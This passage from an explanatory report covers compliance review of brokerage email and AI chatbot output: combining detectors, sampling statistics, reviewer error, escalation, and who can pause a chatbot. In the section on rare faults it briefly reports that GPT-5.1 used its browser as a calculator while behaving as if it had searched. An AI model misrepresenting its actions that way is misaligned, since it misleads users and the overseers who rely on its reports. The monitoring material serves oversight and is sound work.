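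FINRA's 2007 guidance advises firms to consider complementary methods, because each tool has its own weaknesses. How a firm combines them matters as much as which ones it buys. If a flag from any one detector is enough to send a message to review, recall rises and the review queue grows. Requiring a flag from every detector shortens the queue, but a violation that one detector misses then goes unreviewed even if the others caught it.

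A sensible system uses both arrangements. The lexicon and the classifier check every message, and a flag from either sends it on. The classifier's threshold should be low, since its main job at this stage is to avoid misses. A language model then examines the flagged messages, along with the thread, the written rule and any reference documents. In a hypothetical 10,000 messages with 20 violations, the results might be:

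| | Messages in the queue | Violations in it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by lexicon or classifier | 600 | 18 | 3% | 90% |
| After a good language model | 75 | 17 | 23% | 85% |
| After a weaker language model | 72 | 14 | 19% | 70% |

With the good model, people read an eighth as many messages and lose one violation. With the weaker model, the queue looks almost as good but contains four fewer violations than the first stage found, and overall recall is below the 75 percent of the single detector in the earlier example. Managers who watch only the queue would repeat Raymond James's mistake.

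Some evidence suggests that a language model can do this second job well when the question is narrow. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), three models decided whether customers who resembled entries on sanctions lists were the people listed. They wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.3 percent of true matches and failed to clear between 0.3 and 12.5 percent of false matches. Whether two records describe the same person is a much clearer question than whether an email is misleading, so a firm should expect a model to miss more when it reviews messages.

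Adding another AI judge may help little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors and that chaining them improved results only slightly. The lexicon is more likely to fail on different messages from the language model, as the 2007 test of legal searches suggested. Matches on the lexicon's most specific entries, such as a secret project's code name, should go straight to a person whatever the language model concludes. The firm should also keep the messages the language model clears and have people read a sample of them.

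Small firms may be able to skip the classifier and have the language model read everything. A classifier is usually faster and cheaper to run, so it becomes more attractive as volume grows or when a customer is waiting for a chatbot's answer.

Reviewers' decisions can be used as labels to train the classifier, but they mainly cover messages that some detector flagged. Training data drawn only from the lexicon's alerts contains no violations that the lexicon missed, so the firm should add violations found through customer complaints, lookbacks and random samples.

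## Deciding how many messages to sample

However a firm combines its detectors, people have to read some unflagged messages to find out what the detectors missed. They can read only a small fraction, so the firm has to know how much it can learn from a sample of a given size.

### What random review adds to flagging

In random review, software picks messages by chance, regardless of content. The sample can therefore turn up misconduct that nobody thought to put in a lexicon or a classifier's training examples. Knowing the trigger words does not help a broker avoid being selected. In its 2007 guidance, FINRA advises firms that lack confidence in their lexicons to consider adding random review.

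A random sample also lets the firm estimate how much its detector misses. If every unflagged message is equally likely to be selected, the share of violations in the sample is a fair estimate of their share among all unflagged messages. If brokers choose which emails their manager reads, as reportedly happened at Raymond James, the manager can't make this estimate, however many emails they read.

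The guidance describes two ways to set the amount to sample. A firm can choose a percentage for each branch, department or business unit, based on its size, business, customers and location, and include emails from every person there. It can also choose a percentage for each person, which can vary. For example, someone with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher percentage.

The requirement to include everyone matters because a random sample of a whole branch's emails can miss people who send few. If a firm reads 2 percent of the branch's emails, a broker who sent only 50 has about a 36 percent chance of having none in the sample.

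### Wilson-Davis and its 100 emails

Wilson-Davis, a Salt Lake City brokerage with about 36 representatives, traded mostly low-priced securities. Between January and August 2013, its president, who was also its chief compliance officer, reviewed the firm's email himself. He alternated each week between reading 100 emails that the email vendor had selected at random and reading whatever a lexicon of 24 terms had flagged. The random sample therefore averaged fewer than three emails per representative every two weeks.

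In April 2019, the firm settled with FINRA, accepting a censure and a $32,500 fine without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA found that the random emails were not a reasonable amount of the firm's overall communications. The firm also set the number without considering which people, branches or business units had produced the emails. Two terms in the lexicon generated the vast majority of the flags, and at least one of them produced mostly false positives, but the firm changed nothing during the eight months.

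BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), a critical commentary on the settlement, objects that FINRA did not say how many emails the firm should have reviewed or what a better review would have found. Behavox's *Your System is Not Enough* (2020) partly answers the second objection by reporting that FINRA found signs of possible fraud in a former representative's emails and then investigated why the firm had missed them. But nobody has shown that a larger random sample would have included those emails.

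Behavox also reports that many firms review 1 to 2 percent of their emails. If Wilson-Davis's representatives each sent and received 50 emails a working day, the firm handled 18,000 every two weeks and its random sample covered about 0.6 percent. At 25 emails a day, the sample would have covered 1.1 percent, within the usual range. Vigilant (2024) summarizes another settlement, in which an unnamed firm reviewed only 0.26 percent of emails over about four years and paid $45,000. Neither case establishes a safe percentage, and a percentage is a poor guide to what a sample can find.

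### The chance that a sample contains a violation

Suppose a share p of all messages are violations. One message picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such messages are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 in 1,000 messages is of the kind being sought, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

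| Messages sampled | Prevalence 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of including a violation, the firm has to make (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956 messages. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need about 250 hours.

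Wilson-Davis drew about 17 random samples, or 1,700 emails, in eight months. The president had about an 82 percent chance of seeing at least one violation in that time if 1 email in 1,000 broke a rule, and about a 16 percent chance if 1 in 10,000 did.

These figures are correct only if reviewers recognize every violation. If they dismiss a third of real violations, as the junior lawyers did in the opioid case, the firm needs to sample 50% more messages, or about 45,000.

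The number of messages in the archive does not appear in the formula. A firm that reads 1 percent of three million messages reads the required 30,000, but with an archive of 20,000 it would read only 200 and have about a 2 percent chance of finding a violation at this prevalence. The smaller archive would contain two violations, and the firm would have to read more than three quarters of it to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Random review is a weak way for a small firm to find rare misconduct. Behavox suggests reading more messages from particular employees or periods, such as the weeks before a deal is announced, and this is probably a better use of a small firm's time.

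### What a sample without violations can rule out

A reviewer who reads 3,000 messages and finds no violations has learned something, but not that there are none. The same formula shows how common violations could still be. We look for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

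p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If reviewers find no violations in a random sample of n messages, they can put a 95 percent upper bound of 3/n on the true share of violations. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share were higher, at least 95 percent of such samples would contain a violation. For a sample of 3,000 messages, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, explains that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age. A compliance department can apply it to one branch or one chatbot, using only the messages sampled there. Three hundred clean messages from a new branch rule out a rate above about 1 percent in that branch.

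The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the sample contains one violation and about 6.3/n if it contains two. A firm that finds one violation in 3,000 messages should therefore plan for a rate of up to about 1 in 630, even though its best estimate is 1 in 3,000.

### Estimating recall from unflagged messages

Unflagged messages are usually so numerous that even a bound of 1 in 1,000 allows many misses. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million messages and reviewers confirm 90 violations among them. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages and find no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged messages, or 990, could still be violations. The detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 8 percent (90 of 1,080 violations) to 100 percent.

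A larger clean sample narrows the range:

| Unflagged messages read, all harmless | Misses still possible | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 23% |
| 33,000 | 90 | 50% |
| 99,000 | 30 | 75% |

A firm can also start from the recall it wants to demonstrate. *SemReuse* (2026), a study of database searches that use language models, gives the number of misses a target allows. If the search has found G true matches and the target is t, the misses must not exceed

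G × (1 − t) ÷ t.

With 90 violations found, a target of 75 percent allows 30 misses in 990,000 messages, so the firm has to read about 99,000 of them. Few compliance departments can read that many every month, but a department can combine samples from several months if the detector and the mix of messages haven't changed much.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example of how far a small sample can mislead in a legal search. The search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its true recall, the share of all relevant documents that it returns, is 25 percent. If lawyers check 100 documents from each group, their estimate of recall averages 31 percent. About once in 21 attempts, the 100 documents sampled from those left behind include nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100 percent.

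Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain an embarrassing miss. The remedy is to report a range. A compliance officer who has to write "recall is between 8 and 100 percent" has a reason to ask for a larger sample, and a manager who reads it will not take a sample with no misses as proof that the detector is good.

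Errors in reading the sample can distort the estimate in the other direction. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social media company Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that when true prevalence is 0.1 percent, a labeler who wrongly marks just 0.1 percent of harmless items will produce about as many false violations as real ones. If the firm knows the labeler's recall, r, and false-positive rate, f, it can correct the measured prevalence:

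corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f).

For a small sample, it is simpler to have a second person check every apparent violation, since there will be few. This check won't find violations the first reader missed, so a second person should also reread some of the messages marked harmless.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples and has cut labeling costs by more than 90 percent. Similar savings would make a sample of 99,000 messages affordable. But if the model that cleared the messages also labeled the sample, it would probably miss the same violations again, and a different model may share some of its errors, so people still need to label part of the sample.

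### Reading more of the riskier messages

With a simple random draw, reviewers spend most of their time on people and subjects that cause little trouble. In stratified sampling, the firm divides messages into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. For example, FINRA suggests sampling a higher percentage of messages from people with a disciplinary history.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) provide good evidence for that suggestion in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They collected the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 kinds of disclosure on those records as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award and final regulatory actions. In a given year, 0.6 percent of advisers received a new misconduct disclosure. Advisers with an earlier one were five times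 as likely as the average adviser to receive another, even in comparisons within the same firm, county and year.

The risk was highest soon after an offense. About 11 percent of advisers had another misconduct disclosure in the year after one, compared with roughly 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth. A firm could read much more of a broker's email for the first year or two after an offense and then reduce the amount gradually, but it should not return to the normal rate after a few quiet months. It also needs to check the records of new hires, since 44 percent of advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct found work in the industry within a year.

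These figures count disclosures, not emails, so a broker with a record does not necessarily write five times as many bad messages. Egan and colleagues note that one offense can lead to several disclosures in different years, which would exaggerate the short-term risk. Firms may also watch past offenders more closely and so catch more of what they do.

In addition, most future offenders have clean records. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. If they offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly a third of new misconduct. A firm that read only their email would miss the other two thirds, so every adviser's email needs some chance of being selected.

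Because stratified sampling deliberately overrepresents some messages, the firm has to correct for this before estimating a total. Suppose it has 100,000 unflagged messages and reads 1,000 from each of two groups:

| Group | Messages | Read | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers with a misconduct record | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
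| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 280 |

Each message read in the first group stands for ten messages, and each one in the second stands for 90. The general formula for a group's total is

messages in the group × violations found ÷ messages read,

and the firm adds up the results. Here the estimated prevalence is 280 in 100,000, or 0.28 percent. If the firm had simply divided 12 by 2,000, it would have reported 0.6 percent, more than twice as much. The raw counts also suggest that past offenders are nearly the whole problem, when the other group probably has more violations in total. That second estimate is shaky, however, because it depends on two messages, and one more would have added 90 to it.

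A classifier's scores can also define the groups. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for measuring how much harmful content an online platform misses. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people judge every sampled item and the calculation corrects for how often each group was sampled. The paper also suggests that groups with very low prevalence need few samples, which is risky advice for a very large group. If 950,000 of the unflagged messages have low scores, finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 of them is still consistent with 950 violations in the group.

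Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, based on how many people saw it and a model's risk score. A small minimum weight ensures that every item can be selected. The calculation then divides by each item's chance of selection, so the risk model affects which items people or software check but not what counts as a violation. The firm has to store that chance when it draws the sample, because nobody can correct the result later without it.

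### Choosing groups for AI output

A chatbot has no disciplinary history, but a firm can sort the chatbot's output by model version, prompt template, customer group and topic. A prompt template is the fixed instructions that an application sends to the model along with each customer's question. A firm may use one model with separate templates for fee questions, account transfers and marketing emails, and an error in one template may not affect the others.

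A harmless fault in ChatGPT shows how concentrated a problem can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. The company traced this partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as other responses.

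A simple random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about 25 from the Nerdy setting. Reading 200 from each setting instead would make the difference obvious. Sampling each version separately would also have helped, because OpenAI says the habit crept in subtly, and a single instance looks innocent.

A more serious fault in a rarely used template can be missed in the same way. Suppose a template for inherited accounts produces 0.5 percent of a firm's AI output and gives the wrong tax deadline in one answer out of 20. A simple random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about ten from that template, and the chance that at least one of them had the error would be 40 percent. If the firm has 20 templates and reads 100 answers from each, it still reads 2,000 answers, but its chance of seeing the error rises to over 99 percent.

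The firm can't do this for every combination. Five model versions, 20 templates, four customer groups and ten topics make 4,000 combinations, and 100 answers from each would come to 400,000. It is more practical to stratify by one or two of these attributes and record the others for each sampled answer. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, where they use one daily sample to make separate estimates by country, age of the content and part of the site. Those estimates are less precise, but the firm can sample more wherever one looks unusual.

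A firm can stop sampling a new version or template heavily once reviewers have read enough clean answers. Three hundred clean answers, for example, rule out an error rate above about 1 percent. If the firm changes the template, it should start counting again from zero.

Signs of trouble in the conversation can also guide the sample. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. That is modest compared with the factor of five for advisers with a record, but it justifies reading somewhat more of the conversations where the mood worsens. Many customers who receive a wrong answer don't realize it, though, so their mood doesn't worsen.

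### Common faults and rare ones

An AI system may repeat a mistake in every answer on a subject, or make it only when a customer asks something unusual. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and reviewers read a random 100 of them. The table shows how long, on average, they would wait for a wrong answer to appear in their sample.

| Fault | Wrong answers per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
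| Wrong fee in every answer about fees (5% of answers) | 500 | A fifth of a day |
| Error in 1 answer in 1,000 | 10 | 10 days |
| Error in 1 answer in 50,000 | 0.2 | 500 days |

In each case, reviewers read one answer in 100, so about 100 customers get a wrong answer before the sample includes one. The percentage matters here in a way it did not for measuring prevalence. A firm that wants to find faults after 20 wrong answers instead of 100 has to read 5 percent of its output, however large that output is. A 1 percent sample is the wrong control for any kind of wrong answer that would be disastrous if 100 customers received it.

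Once reviewers find a common fault, the firm can usually fix the template and search the archive for other answers with the same mistake. A rare fault is harder to diagnose from one example, because the reviewer may not know what triggered it. The firm can send the model several hundred slight variations of the question and see which ones produce the error.

AI developers can review much larger samples because software reads them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes taking real ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next answer. The researchers then check those answers for known and unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. They expected to detect a new kind only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003 percent. By the rule of three, that is the upper bound on the rate of misbehavior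 when 100,000 answers contain none.

The method would have revealed a fault nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In the later GPT-5.4, graders found this in about 35 of every 100,000 real answers. At that rate, someone who reads 100 random answers has a 3.5 percent chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 8,500 to have a 95 percent chance.

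For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation had predicted fewer than two cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test setup and the live product, which a larger sample from the same setup would not correct.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing even in a sample of a million, about the same chance as a 1-in-1,000 violation has in a sample of 100. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting the result for the uneven sampling, but this works only if someone can guess where that is.

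Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare behavior before it occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test question is to produce a particular bad answer, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of questions grows, so the researchers could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The developer has to choose the behavior in advance, so the method can't replace random review for finding unexpected behavior.

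*PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses from a small model for each of 20 prompts to collect examples of rare behavior, and labeled them for seven traits, such as profanity or Chinese characters. Software can check for simple patterns like these at almost any scale. But to notice a kind of violation that nobody has described yet, a person or a model has to read and judge the whole answer, so each message in the sample takes far more work to review.

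## Reading flagged messages and escalating them

Firms sample messages to find what their detectors miss, but reviewers spend most of their time on messages the detectors flag. A flag protects people only if a reviewer recognizes the violation and someone with authority acts on it. Both steps can fail, partly because the queues of flagged messages are so long.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

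Suppose a firm's systems send a million messages a day, of which 100 are violations. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate flags 90 of the violations and 9,999 harmless messages, or about 10,090 in all. At two minutes each, these alerts take about 336 hours to read, which is a full day's work for 48 people who each read for seven hours. A stricter setting needs far fewer people:

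| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | 10,090 | 1,060 |
| Violations among them | 90 | 60 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Reviewers needed | 48 | 5 |
| Violations not flagged | 10 | 40 |

The strict detector saves 43 salaries but misses 30 more violations a day. The longer queue therefore takes about ten more hours to read for each extra violation in it. If an hour costs the firm $60, that is $600 per extra violation.

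The firm pays for reading flagged messages, but customers initially bear most of the harm from missed violations. If the average missed violation costs a customer $2,000, spending $600 to prevent one is worthwhile overall. But if only one customer in ten recovers the money from the firm, the firm expects to pay $200 per missed violation, so it saves money by using the strict detector. Fines can correct this incentive, but only when a regulator finds out about the missed violations.

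Reviewing harmless messages also intrudes on the privacy of the people who wrote them. Brokers know that their firm reads their email, but someone who has told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may not expect an employee to open the conversation. With the sensitive detector, reviewers open about ten times as many harmless conversations.

The worst arrangement is to run the sensitive detector with only enough staff for the strict one. Five reviewers would have about 12 seconds for each of the day's 10,090 alerts, too little to read the thread. Even with forty reviewers, who can close 8,400 alerts a day, the backlog grows by 1,690 a day and reaches four days' work after 20 working days. A manager then has a strong incentive to let reviewers close alerts in bulk.

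### Alerts that reviewers closed without investigating

Great Point Capital is a Chicago brokerage with about 200 representatives in 26 branches, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*. One representative sent retail customers more than a thousand misleading emails about private placements, which are securities sold without a public offering. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* reports that the firm's system flagged 130 of these emails, and supervisory staff marked all 130 as compliant.

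The detector caught at most 13 percent of the emails, but its 130 flags should have been enough to draw at least one objection. If each reading had even a one in ten chance of drawing an objection, independently of the others, the chance of 130 approvals in a row would have been about one in a million. Occasional lapses of attention can't explain that. More likely, the same people applied the same wrong standard every time or had stopped reading.

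Some of the false claims were easy to check. Dozens of the emails called the representative an investment banker, although he lacked the FINRA registration for that work, and the firm could have confirmed this in its own records within a minute. The firm acted only after a regulator's request led it to investigate internally, and it then let him resign.

Great Point handled its trade alerts no better. FINRA found that the firm's written procedures did not describe what compliance associates should evaluate in an alert or when they should escalate it. No one had to check the associates' decisions to close alerts. In the April 2026 settlement, the firm accepted a $250,000 fine, and a senior manager had to certify within 90 days that the firm had fixed the problems.

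TradingBlock, another Chicago brokerage, did have a sensible written rule. Reviewers had to enter a comment explaining their decision on every trade alert and escalate potentially manipulative trading to the chief operations and compliance officers. But FINRA found that staff routinely closed alerts with a generic comment that the system had already filled in. The firm paid $210,000 in June 2026.

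A pre-filled comment saves perhaps 20 seconds per alert, but it removes the only evidence that the reviewer thought about the case, because careful and careless decisions get the same comment. The software could require the reviewer to name the fact that made the alert harmless, such as "the customer asked about a transfer, not a return." A reviewer could still paste in the same answer without thinking, but a manager could catch this by counting identical comments.

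TradingBlock also built software that automatically cancelled potential wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity, but it had no procedure for investigating those trades for patterns of manipulation. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its filter blocks a forbidden answer 50 times for one user and nobody looks at the user.

The largest of these cases concerned alerts on customers' accounts. From January 2016 to April 2020, a J.P. Morgan Securities representative put customers, some of them elderly, into concentrated positions in high-yield securities bought partly with borrowed money. The firm's monitoring generated nearly 10,000 alerts on his accounts, more than 2,500 of them for over-concentration, according to Nicholson's *FINRA Fines J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25M Over Supervisory Failures*. Supervisors resolved many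 of these with boilerplate, without reviewing the individual customer.

That was about nine alerts every working day on one person's accounts, for more than four years. The total made the problem obvious, but it was hard to see when the alerts were closed one at a time. A firm should therefore count alerts by sender as well as read them, and investigate any sender whose count passes a set number, even if each alert had an innocent explanation.

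Staff did escalate some concerns that he was trading without his customers' permission. He replied that he phoned customers before each trade, and the firm did not verify this, although it could have called a few of them to check. The firm also dropped a plan to send his customers letters about their account activity after he objected, and it made an exception that let him withhold written notices of margin calls (demands for more money to back a loan). It changed dozens of customers' recorded risk tolerance from "moderate" to "aggressive" without asking them.

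Markets fell in March 2020, and the customers had to sell at steep losses. The firm has paid more than $55 million in awards and settlements, about 17 times its $3.25 million fine. Spending an hour on each of the 10,000 alerts would have taken one person roughly six years. The cost of that labor looks small next to the payouts, though some of the losses would have occurred anyway. FINRA's case grew out of its review of a client's arbitration claim (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Great Point, TradingBlock and J.P. Morgan Securities all settled without admitting or denying the findings.

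### Why people overlook rare violations

A reviewer working through the sensitive detector's queue closes about 110 harmless alerts for every real one. Experiments suggest that people get worse at spotting things as those things become rarer, even when they are no harder to see.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. At the lowest rate, they gave up searching in less time than they usually needed to find a tool.

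Some of these misses may come from habitual responses rather than failures of perception. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and misses fell sharply. An undo button is easy to add to any review tool, but it is unlikely to solve the whole problem, because even experts with time to think miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary work over several months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 percent.

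Reading an email differs from searching a picture, partly because the review software usually highlights the phrase that caused the flag. The closest experiment is probably Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which people had to pick out malicious emails from a stream. They did worse when 1 percent of the emails were malicious than when 5 or 20 percent were.

If these results carry over even roughly, the sensitive detector has less of an advantage than it first appears. Suppose reviewers miss 30 percent of violations in a queue where 1 percent of alerts are real, and 20 percent in a queue where 6 percent are. They catch 63 of the 90 violations in the long queue and 48 of the 60 in the short one. The 43 extra reviewers therefore catch 15 more violations a day, instead of the 30 more they would catch if reviewers missed none, and each additional catch takes 20 hours of review.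 Raymond James was still wrong to tune its list only for fewer false positives, but a shorter queue does help reviewers.

Reviewers also defer to the software. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced most of the events needing a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it, although both groups had accurate gauges. Merrill Lynch's staff, who tended to overlook complaints that carried no flag, seem to have behaved similarly.

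An explicit recommendation can do more harm than no recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

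This matters when a language model summarizes each alert and proposes a decision, which is an increasingly common design. If the model writes "likely harmless, customer joking," a tired reviewer will probably agree. The human step then adds little recall, even though a person approved every decision on record. As with Merrill's flags, the firm can hide the model's assessment until the reviewer has decided and send disagreements to a third reader. That takes longer, so it may make sense only for the alerts that involve the most potential harm. For the rest, the firm should at least track how often reviewers overrule the model. If that rate is near zero, the firm has to find out whether the model is excellent or nobody is checking it.

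Weapons are rare in luggage, so airports project images of them onto X-rays of real bags. This makes threats seem more common, and screeners learn immediately when they miss one. A compliance department can put known violations into its queue for the same reasons.

### What an escalation procedure has to settle

Reviewers need written criteria they can apply to the message in front of them. An instruction like "Escalate anything suspicious" leaves each reviewer to invent a standard. A useful criterion names a fact, such as that the sender promised a return, claimed a qualification the firm has no record of, or has had three alerts in a month. Reviewers should also know what to look up before closing an alert. In June 2026, FINRA faulted Westpark Capital, a Los Angeles brokerage, for procedures that did not address whether and how supervisors should escalate concerns about investment recommendations.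 Westpark neither admitted nor denied the findings.

But criteria can be too exact. If the rule is three alerts in a month, a broker with two a month never triggers it. Reviewers should be free to escalate a case that worries them even if it meets no criterion, and nobody should count it against them if the case turns out to be harmless.

Deadlines should run from when a message is flagged. If they run from when a reviewer opens the alert, a four-day backlog won't appear in the figures. An alert that passes its deadline should go to a supervisor automatically, since otherwise the easiest way to deal with a difficult case is to leave it.

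Someone else then has to check a share of the closed alerts. Nobody complains about an alert that a reviewer wrongly closed, because the person at risk doesn't know it existed. In the longer queue above, reviewers who miss 30 percent of violations wrongly close 27 alerts a day out of about 10,030. One person can recheck 200 closed alerts a day. If those are picked at random, there is a 42 percent chance that they include at least one of the mistakes, and a 93 percent chance over a week. The firm will find more of them if it also picks alerts with high scores, alerts on people who have had several, and alerts closed within a few seconds. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision.

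Escalation only helps if the person who receives the case can act on it. At J.P. Morgan Securities, the man under review had enough influence to stop letters to his own customers. Successful salespeople often have such influence, which is why the conflict-of-interest provisions in Rule 3110 matter. The person who decides an escalated case should not earn more for finding no problem, and should be able to impose at least a temporary restriction without anyone else's consent.

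A committee is useful for overseeing escalation but too slow to decide single cases. FINRA (2025) describes one that Velox Clearing formed from senior managers of all departments after misconduct that led to an SEC order. It meets monthly, reviews figures on potential and actual suspicious activity reports, and oversees their filing. Such a committee can notice that escalations fell by half after a change in staff, but a monthly meeting is too late to decide whether to stop a broker who is calling retirees the next day.

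Firms must report some cases externally. A US brokerage generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury after it first detects facts that may require one, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. It must also phone the authorities immediately about urgent matters. FINRA's Rule 4530 gives a firm 30 days to report certain serious breaches of its own, counted from when it concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that they occurred, so closing an alert doesn't stop the deadline from running.

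### Who can pause an AI system

A supervisor can restrict a single broker, but restricting a chatbot may affect every customer, so firms are tempted to reserve that decision for senior managers, who take longer to reach.

If a chatbot quotes the wrong fee 500 times a day and the decision to switch off that topic waits two days for a meeting, 1,000 more customers get the wrong figure. Pausing a topic should require less seniority than restarting it, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a wrong answer.

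This works best when reviewers have several ways to intervene. A reviewer who can only turn off the whole chatbot will hesitate, with good reason. Developers can let staff disable a single prompt template or topic, withdraw an agent's permission to send email, or return to an earlier version of the model. Returning to an earlier version needs some care, because it may have faults that the newer one fixed.

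A brokerage might write its rules for a chatbot like this:

| Finding | First step | Who can order it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee in one answer | Correct it with the customer | Any reviewer | Two working days |
| Same wrong fee in three answers | Switch off fee answers; begin a lookback | Reviewer on duty | One hour |
| Recommendation from a chatbot that should make none | Switch off product questions | Principal on duty | One hour |
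| Agent emails customers without permission | Withdraw its access to email | Engineer or principal on duty | Immediately |
| Apparent threat to someone's life | Send to a trained investigator, who can call the police | Any reviewer | Immediately |

The limits are only examples, and a small firm may have one person in most of these roles. But somebody should hold each power whenever the chatbot is running, including nights and weekends, when many compliance departments are closed.

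The product manager is in a similar position to the successful broker. A manager whose bonus depends on usage shouldn't be able to veto a pause, but should have a say in how long it lasts, because they know best what customers lose in the meantime.

Reporting to outside bodies is simplest where the law defines when a report is required. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC's tip line for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), signatories that develop the most capable models have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, counted from when they learn that their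 model was involved. They therefore have to record when anyone on their staff first learned of the model's involvement.

Threats of violence are much harder, because a developer usually has to decide for itself when to call the police.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account. The dispute is mainly about what she told the chatbot and how OpenAI responded, so it goes beyond review of the model's own text. But the case followed the same steps as any alert.

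O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account, and reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had considered alerting police. If this version is right, the detector worked, and people read the flagged material and judged it serious enough for a ban.

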